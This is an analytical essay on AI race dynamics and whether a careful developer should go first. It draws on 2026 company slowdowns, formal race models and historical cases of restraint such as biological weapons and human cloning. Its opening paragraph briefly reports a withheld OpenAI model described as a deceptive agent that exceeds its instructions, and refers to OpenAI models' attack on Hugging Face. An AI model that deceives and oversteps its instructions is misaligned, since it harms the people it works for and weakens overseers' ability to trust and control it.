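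The news came two days before Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, an awkward time for OpenAI to give up a product. That sacrifice is better evidence of a working norm than a published framework is. But OpenAI also had other reasons to withhold the model. A deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the company was under scrutiny after its models' attack on Hugging Face. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

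Anthropic announced its own slowdown on November 30. It had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

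Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor.

Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's own period is about a sixth to a quarter as long, although he says it may grow. The gap gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company is willing to adopt alone.

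Six weeks is a significant delay when a company's closest rivals are only months behind. The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Some of the work also has commercial value, because better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public.

These measures show that Anthropic can slow down without a binding promise to do so. They also leave Anthropic's leaders free to end the delay when they choose. Amodei says they will extend the delay if they aren't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

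## How going first speeds up everyone else

A company that goes first and later slows down may still leave the whole field moving faster than if it had never started. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, slows a race that its own models have helped speed up. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. It's much harder to say by how much, or whether a careful leader gains enough to justify the acceleration.

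### How a leader speeds up its rivals

A leader can speed up its rivals by showing that something can be done, by attracting money and talent to the field, and by frightening other companies into releasing products earlier.

Developers spend a lot of effort on approaches that fail. Once one company has a working product, its rivals know that at least one approach works and can devote their computing power to it. This helps explain how DeepSeek could follow OpenAI's first reasoning model so quickly. A careful company that keeps its methods secret still reveals that a working approach exists whenever it releases a product.

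A successful product also persuades investors that the field is worth funding. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Demand for computing would have raised this spending somewhat anyway. But the money pays for data centers that many developers can use, not just the one that impressed investors. Staff also move to other developers, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

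Companies move faster when they fear falling behind a competitor. ChatGPT alarmed Google into hurrying out its own chatbot. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that three years later, in December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond. In Qi's model of two companies choosing when to release, both release earlier if the first one to market captures more of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that a company that delays a release to run more tests risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

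*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people behaved in a simple two-player race. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance 1.5 steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

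The researchers predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players also seemed to take fewer risks when ahead and more when behind, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

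When researchers find a pattern after their main predictions fail, they need a new experiment to confirm it. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. If the pattern is real, though, a lead makes it easier for a careful company to stay careful and harder for its rivals to do the same.

### A race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which several later models build on, describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

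Suppose the leader has a capability of 3, and its only rival has a capability of 2.6 and takes no precautions. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, it wins only if 3 − s is greater than 2.6, so s must be below 0.4. Even at the safest level that still wins, the risk of disaster is about 0.6. If the leader were any more careful, it would lose to a rival whose AI is certain to cause a disaster. The leader would need a lead of 1 to be fully safe.

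Most rivals would also like to avoid a disaster. How much they will risk depends on what the model calls enmity, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Suppose that the leader is ahead by Δ and everyone knows it. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). So the rival has no reason to cut its precautions further as long as

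s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

With an enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 0.2. Halving the enmity between two teams therefore reduces the risk as much here as doubling the lead would.

The table shows the risk of disaster that the paper's formulas give when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

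| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

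More surprisingly, teams have less reason to gamble when they don't know how they compare. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Everyone learns a good deal about both from a successful launch, so a first mover may give its rivals more reason to gamble.

Every team in the model has the same preferences, so the leader takes more precautions only because its lead allows it to. Suppose instead that the leader insisted on full safety in the example with an enmity of 1. A rival that wanted to avoid disaster could then win with a safety level of just under 0.6. The leader would lose, but the risk would be about 0.4, instead of the 0.6 that results when it fights to stay ahead. Fighting to win reduces the risk only if the rival would be reckless whatever the leader did.

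### Rushing, or waiting for someone else to go first

Unlike Armstrong's teams, the two companies in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) can learn from each other's mistakes. Each either releases its product now or tests it privately and decides later. If a released product is unsafe, it causes harm, everyone finds out, and the company withdraws it. Because developers build AI in similar ways, one company's accident is also evidence that the other's product is unsafe.

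Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and that there is a 20% chance they are unsafe. Supplying the whole market with a safe product earns 1 in each period, and supplying it with an unsafe one costs 4.5. Releasing now therefore loses 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). Suppose also that private testing would detect any danger. Both companies would then do best if they waited, but one that releases first keeps more than half of the market later:

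- If it keeps 70%, the extra 20 points of market share are worth 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.2). That exceeds the loss of 0.1, so both companies rush.
- If it keeps 60%, the extra share is worth 0.08, so rushing alone doesn't pay. But if both companies release at once, they split the loss and bear only 0.05 each. Each will therefore rush if it expects the other to.
- If it keeps 55%, the extra share is worth only 0.04, and both wait.

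Choi and colleagues call the middle case a race driven by fear of missing out. A careful company has influence here because a believable promise to wait would give its rival a reason to wait too.

The opposite problem can arise when private testing is poor. Each company would then prefer the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, much as Boeing learned from the Comet's crashes. As a result, sometimes fewer companies release early than would be best for their combined profits. Higher risk makes this more likely, until the danger is so great that neither company releases early whether they compete or cooperate.

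The two companies are identical, so the model has no especially careful leader. It also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which isn't true if the product is a downloadable AI model or if an accident kills everyone.

### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from competition. In the model, three identical companies take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, each spends half its computing power on making AI more capable. They finish in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common speed limit that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. Several of the model's inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the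 results are illustrative.

The companies go faster than the common rule would allow, partly because they are competing for a commercial prize. Each also counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, because its rivals bear the rest. Without the competition for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. This is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves, so the competition appears to explain almost all of the extra risk.

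The answer changes if each company first has to count all of the danger it creates. That alone lowers the probability to 33%, so the contest explains only 39% of the extra risk. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger gives everything it gains from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65%, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the assumed racing speed, so the model can't show whether the prize is why AI companies race.

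In the main version, every company uses 5% of its computing power for safety, so a careful leader can differ from the others only by going slower. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The benefit is substantial, though the company that holds back would give up a lot.

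Matching the share of computing power that a leader devotes to safety would also achieve less than expected, because it could speed up the race in capability. In another version, all three companies raise this share to 25%. They then feel able to race faster, so capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

### When the most reckless company sets the level

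A careful leader has even less influence in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own AI, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals therefore reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some care more about safety than others, and the player that most wants to win determines how strict those restrictions can be.

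The Future of Life Institute's grades, which range from C+ to F, suggest that real developers haven't ended up with equal precautions. One reason may be that precautions can attract customers and staff, an effect Polborn leaves out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition can push companies to invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize profit, although it also leaves them less money to invest. Polborn's result is most convincing for dangers that customers don't notice and that any single developer could unleash.

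The models also differ on how the number of players affects risk. In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two players, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. Under one set of assumptions, his formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 4.5% with five. With more players, slightly loosening one's restrictions is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each player.

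Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, concluded instead that a careful company can slow its competitors. If they believe its commitment, they should respond by slowing down too, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. In the same model, though, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding more companies shifts resources toward speed. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether they took part or not.

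### How quickly followers catch up

A careful leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts, and leads in AI are short. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a broad index of capability, slightly longer than the three-month gap it measured in October 2025.

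The gap is wider on some harder or less familiar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the four-month average may understate the gap.

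Leads used to be longer, though differences in method make the comparison rough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A follower can also match one of the leader's models and still be behind the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that by June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched the score of GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

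None of these figures measures how much a leader speeds up its followers. To measure that, we would need to know when the followers would have reached the same point on their own. We would see a short gap if followers were copying the leader, but also if everyone were making the same progress independently.

### When a head start buys time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would take 24 months to build a dangerous model if a careful one stayed out. If the careful company takes part, it builds such a model in 14 months, but its example cuts the careless company's time to 18 months. The careful company then stops and spends its four-month lead studying the model.

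The world then gets 14 months of ordinary safety research and 4 months of research on the dangerous model itself, instead of 24 months of ordinary research. Those 4 months have to achieve as much as 10 ordinary ones, so research on the real model must be at least 2.5 times as productive. If the leader has a lead of L months and has brought its rival's arrival forward by P months, the required productivity is

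1 + P/L

If the leader hasn't sped anyone up, any advantage from studying the real model is enough to justify going first. But if it has a four-month lead and has sped up its rival by a year, its safety research has to be four times as productive as research done without the model. Anthropic's argument that some safety research is possible only on frontier models implies that the gain in productivity is high for that research. Nobody has good estimates of how large the gain is.

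A head start is most valuable when the leader can finish a specific job before others catch up and the benefit lasts afterwards. For example, the organizations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use it to repair flaws in their software. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, these organizations had until about autumn before anyone could download a similar model. The repairs would still protect people after that.

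The leader also has to be willing to give up its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when a company that cares only about profit would do so. In its model, two companies can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge improves at a slower, steady rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

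If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did, so racing forever is no longer stable. In between, it can be stable for both to race, or for the leader to hold back until the follower catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected profit, which is small but enough to make a company interested only in profit race.

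A leader may also not pause if safety knowledge has fallen too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much. A careful company is therefore more likely to manage a pause early, while the gap is small. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about harm to others, which is how a careful leader is supposed to differ from its rivals.

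They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most advanced models, because a company that cheats can build a large lead before anyone responds. Armstrong's finding that information makes races more dangerous comes from a model in which teams choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to gamble. Companies that can watch and respond to each other may instead slow down together. A careful leader would therefore do best to reveal how fast it is moving but keep its methods secret.

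If the leader uses each new model to build the next one faster, it keeps its lead but gains no time for safety. Its rivals have to match a more advanced model, and safety knowledge falls further behind capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors gives up a little of this advantage, but the wait is short compared with even a four-month lead.

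## What happened when careful actors held back

If joining a race speeds it up, staying out should slow it down. Advocates of going first answer that someone less careful will build the technology anyway, so staying out mainly changes who sets the rules. Companies and governments have several times held back from something they could have built or sold, and these cases provide a partial test. The relevant questions for each are whether others could build the technology, whether they did, whether a norm formed anyway, and what the abstainer lost.

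### The chatbots of 2022

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* traces it to Meena, a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas that Google described in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. They also held back its more powerful successor, LaMDA. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022, but according to Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, it decided not to after his belief that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among the staff. In August, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, it let the public try LaMDA in an app, but only in a few structured scenarios.

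Safety was only one of Google's reasons for holding back its chatbot LaMDA. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in less than a day after users goaded it into praising Hitler, and Google had a more valuable reputation to protect. A chatbot that gives a single answer also leaves less room for search advertising. Entrepreneur reports that at a staff meeting about a week after ChatGPT's launch, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, cited "reputational risk" and said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, stressed quality, saying LaMDA still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent, partly because it hadn't had enough training on human feedback.

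Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she says the company fired her, gave a less generous explanation for Google's caution. She argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. If she was right, Google would stop waiting once it had such a reason, whether or not the chatbot had become safe.

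According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic held back because it worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. This is his own account, but it is easier to believe because Anthropic, a startup of roughly 50 people, had much more to gain from a launch than Google did.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had more than a million users within five days. In December Google declared a "code red". According to The Decoder, this meant adding generative AI within months to all its major services with more than a billion users. Google also proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its reviews of possible harms.

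Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes how the rush affected safety reviews. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told reviewers that they might have to compromise. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness. When employees then tested Google's new chatbot, Bard, one found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed.

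In March 2023 members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. She overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google soon released Bard to the public as an "experiment". Gennai said a group of senior leaders had made the decision and the launch included stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google had resisted its own engineers for more than two years before responding to a popular rival in less than four months.

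Meta had been cautious too. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said its chatbot BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". So the large companies already had something like a norm against releasing chatbots that might say terrible things. The norm depended on each company having a reputation to lose, and OpenAI had less to lose. A Google employee told The Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for".

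Google held back its chatbot, but in 2017 its researchers had published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its rivals depend. One of the transformer's inventors, Noam Shazeer, worked on LaMDA with De Freitas. Both left in 2021, frustrated that Google wouldn't release it, and founded Character.AI, a startup with less to lose than Google. Its chatbots play fictional characters and real people. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots, and the following year the company stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with them.

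### Whether restraint bought any time

Claude may have helped start the race even though Anthropic kept it private, according to an unverified story. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report, cites four unnamed people who said that Sam Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and ordered his staff to release one as quickly as possible. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, had earlier reported that OpenAI employees unexpectedly received two weeks' notice of ChatGPT's launch, after spending the year working toward GPT-4. That report supports the claim that OpenAI rushed, but the connection to Claude depends on the anonymous sources.

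OpenAI was already developing similar products and had considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. So even if rumors about Claude did hasten ChatGPT's launch, they brought it forward by only about three and a half months. Amodei estimates that by waiting, Anthropic probably gained the world "a few months". The two effects could roughly cancel out, in which case Anthropic gave up a great deal to undo an acceleration it had caused by building Claude.

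Google might also have launched its chatbot soon. Fortune (2025) quotes Pichai as saying that "in a different world" the company would probably have released it a few months later. Saying so makes Google look less slow, which gave him a reason to say it, but no one has suggested that either company's restraint could have delayed popular chatbots by many years.

Holding back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME, and Amodei thinks the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Reuters reported that it spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. But the company survived the loss. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it was expected to seek a valuation more than double the $965 billion at which it had valued itself in May, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

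In 2024 Amodei told TIME he suspected that withholding Claude had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best jointly by cooperating, but each gains individually by betraying the other. By 2026 Anthropic was warier of holding back alone. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that a slowdown has to cover the whole industry, although the company postponed some of its own training by six weeks that November.

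The chatbot case supports the claim that when one company holds back, it leaves the choice to others, at least when a rival is only months behind. It doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had launched first. Claude might have shaped people's expectations, or it might have been a minor product that prompted Google to act earlier. The case also doesn't test joint restraint, because OpenAI had made no agreement to wait, or what happens when a capable company stays out altogether, because both companies that held back kept building.

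Anthropic's restraint was also nearly invisible at the time. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, studies costly signals, which are statements or actions that reveal an actor's intentions because the actor would lose something by backing down. Withholding Claude was costly, and it later earned Anthropic credibility among people worried about AI. But Anthropic didn't publish its explanation until March 2023, when Google and Microsoft were already rushing to compete with chatbots, so few people could have copied its example before then.

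In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that the company still published a 244-page account of the model. Within six months, its rival Google did something similar by restricting Gemini 4 Argon, though Google also had reasons of its own.

### Plutonium reprocessing

In the 1970s the United States tried much more publicly to lead by abstaining. Reprocessing plants can separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and governments can use that plutonium in new fuel or in bombs. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

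In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel in the United States indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow. A large private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, was nearly finished and never opened. Carter said he wasn't trying to impose his policy on countries such as France, Britain and Japan, which already had plants and had less energy of their own.

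France, Britain and Japan continued with plans to reprocess spent nuclear fuel after President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977. France expanded its plant at La Hague and took in used fuel from abroad. Britain approved a new plant in 1978, opened it in 1994 and ran it until 2018. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel that had come from the United States, and within months Carter agreed to let its first plant start. In 1993 Japan began building a much larger plant at Rokkasho, which was due to open in 1997 and was still unfinished in 2025.

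Carter's example failed to persuade the countries that mattered most. Britain ended up with about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, some of it belonging to foreign customers. International inspectors assume that a country could make a bomb with 8 kilograms, so this is enough for roughly 17,500 bombs.

Carter's restriction on commercial reprocessing also cost the United States fairly little. President Reagan lifted it in 1981, but no company took up reprocessing, mostly because fresh uranium was cheaper. Germany abandoned a large reprocessing plant in 1989 amid protests and rising costs. Economics eventually did more than Carter's example to discourage reprocessing.

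A narrower norm against exporting reprocessing plants did form. In 1978 the main nuclear suppliers, including France, published guidelines that called for restraint in selling them. American pressure also ended French plans to supply such plants to South Korea in 1976 and Pakistan in 1978. South Korea depended on the United States for its defense and for help with its reactors, so Washington could threaten to withhold that support, which was more effective than setting an example.

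### Whether suppliers keep their influence

The leverage over South Korea supports an argument that American reactor manufacturers still make. When the United States exports nuclear technology, it can require inspections and forbid the buyer to reprocess American fuel without permission. If American companies leave the market, buyers will turn to Russia or China, and the United States will lose its say over how they use the technology. The argument for going first in AI is very similar, but it is about entering a market early instead of staying in one.

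There is good evidence for the part of the first-mover argument that says countries supplying nuclear technology can influence how buyers use it. In 1977 Japan had to ask the United States for permission to reprocess spent fuel. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up reprocessing and uranium enrichment, both of which can produce material for a bomb, in a nuclear agreement with the United States. It then bought its reactors from South Korea, but their design included American technology, so the United States kept some influence without winning the main contract.

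Inspections depend only partly on who sells the reactor. In 1992 the main suppliers, a group that includes Russia, agreed to require international inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, with a few exceptions. A supplier anxious to stay in the market may also weaken its terms. Saudi Arabia spent years resisting the conditions that the Emirates had accepted, and American supporters of a deal warned that the Saudis could buy from China or Russia instead. A government that gives in to such a warning may win the contract but lose some of the safeguards it wanted the contract to secure.

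### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His advisers doubted that the weapons were useful in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the government to stop, also argued that poorer countries could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By his reasoning, a powerful country had a particular interest in not being the first to develop such weapons.

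The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nearly every country has now joined. But the treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union exploited this almost immediately.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and a year later it secretly set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't acknowledge the program until 1992, after a defector exposed it.

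American restraint may have been hard to believe as well as hard to enforce. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States still had a secret program. They were wrong, but without inspections each government had to guess what the other was doing.

Biological weapons are the best historical example of a careful actor holding back while a less careful one pressed ahead. The United States ran an offensive program from 1943 to 1969, and after it stopped, the Soviet Union expanded its own. It isn't clear that continuing the American program would have helped, because the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and the American program hadn't stopped it. The United States lost little by ending its program, as it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

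The norm against biological weapons had some value even though governments broke it. The Soviet Union had to hide its weapons, so it couldn't openly threaten anyone with them, and the norm turned an accident into a scandal. Iraq also produced biological weapons in secret in the 1980s. Today no government openly defends having them.

### Police facial recognition

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three technology companies withdrew from police facial recognition within days of each other. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use.

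Researchers had already shown that such systems could be unreliable. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, including IBM's and Microsoft's. The error rate was as high as 35% for darker-skinned women but below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

Police forces used other suppliers. Established companies such as NEC and Idemia stayed in the market, and so did Clearview AI, a startup that had copied billions of photographs from the web without asking the people in them. By 2022 Clearview said more than 3,100 US agencies had used its service.

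Specialist companies already supplied most police forces with facial recognition when the three companies withdrew, so careless companies did not take over from careful ones. Microsoft said it had not sold the technology to any US police department, and Amazon had only a few known police customers. The three companies therefore lost little business.

They may not have given up much influence either, because customers can easily ignore a supplier that only gives advice. Amazon had advised police to rely only on matches that its software rated at least 99% certain. Its best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, said in 2019 that it didn't set any threshold.

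Legal restrictions came from local and state governments. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, a year before the companies acted, and Boston did the same in June 2020. Maine passed a strict state law in 2021, but New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022. Congress had passed no national law by 2025. The companies' withdrawals may have helped campaigners by making the technology look disreputable, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the protests.

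### Human cloning

Restraint has lasted much better in human reproductive cloning. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In principle, others could now try to clone people. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton had banned federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off.

A European agreement against human cloning opened for signature in 1998, Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United States has no national ban, although several states ban it. In late 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced any evidence, and nobody has ever confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

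Cloning science kept advancing while scientists held back from cloning people. Researchers in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a team in Shanghai reported the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. But the Shanghai team had implanted 79 embryos to get those two monkeys, and Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Such low success rates make restraint easier, because a doctor who tried to clone a person would probably cause many miscarriages and some very sick babies.

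Few people want a clone anyway. Most couples who can't conceive have other options, such as in vitro fertilization or donated eggs. Cloning has become a business where demand exists and the law allows it. Companies will clone a pet dog for about $50,000.

Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, spoke out against cloning people. That work gave him authority on the subject that an outsider would have lacked, which gives some support to the case for going first. But he didn't have to clone a person to be taken seriously.

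### When restraint holds

| Case | Could others build it? | Did they? | Did a norm form anyway? | What did the abstainer lose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots, 2022 | Yes | Yes, within months | No, and Google's caution gave way | The consumer lead (Anthropic); a head start (Google) |
| Plutonium reprocessing, 1977 | Yes | Yes, openly | Only against exporting plants | One nearly finished plant |
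| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Yes, in secret | Yes, by treaty | Very little |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Yes | Yes, and most already did | In some cities and states | Few sales |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | Probably, but not safely | No confirmed case | Yes, by law in many countries | Almost nothing |

Four things made it easier to hold back from human cloning: few laboratories had the skill, few people wanted a clone, a violation would be fairly easy to prove, and there were laws to follow. A DNA test can identify a clone, and a doctor who wanted to be famous for creating one would have to allow a test. A doctor who wanted to keep it secret might get away with it, so the evidence shows only that no case has been confirmed.

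Every other case lacked at least one of these advantages. Soviet scientists could hide a weapons program in ordinary-looking institutes. Reprocessing plants are too big to hide, but France, Britain and Japan wanted the energy, and no treaty prohibited them from separating plutonium. Police forces wanted facial recognition and had plenty of suppliers. In 2022 only a handful of companies could build a good chatbot, but demand was enormous and no law prohibited releasing one.

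Five cases are too few to determine which condition matters most, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. Demand may well matter most, because weak demand also makes a law easier to pass and reduces what an actor loses by holding back.

 

Frontier AI in 2026 has some of these advantages. There are few frontier developers, and their model releases are widely noticed. But demand is very strong, outsiders can't see training, and there is no treaty. Governments could change some of this, for example by requiring outside evaluators to monitor training, but they couldn't easily change demand.

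Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was also well timed, because Britain had already proposed a draft treaty banning them and other governments soon had a specific agreement to sign. Carter had no comparable agreement to offer in 1977, and neither did Anthropic in 2022.

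## Whether "someone else will build it" justifies building

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers him well-paid work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who would do the research with far more enthusiasm. Taking the job would let him support his family and slow the research.

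Advocates of going first think a careful AI company is in much the same position as George. Rivals have often gone ahead when careful actors held back, as happened with chatbots in 2022. But even if George is right about the other candidate, he could still be wrong to take the job.

### What George should do

A consequentialist judges an action by comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. Harm is counted the same way. An engineer at an oil company is responsible only for the emissions she causes beyond what her replacement would have caused, and if she cares about the climate, she may cause less. MacAskill's real-life example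 is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. By this reasoning, George should probably take the job.

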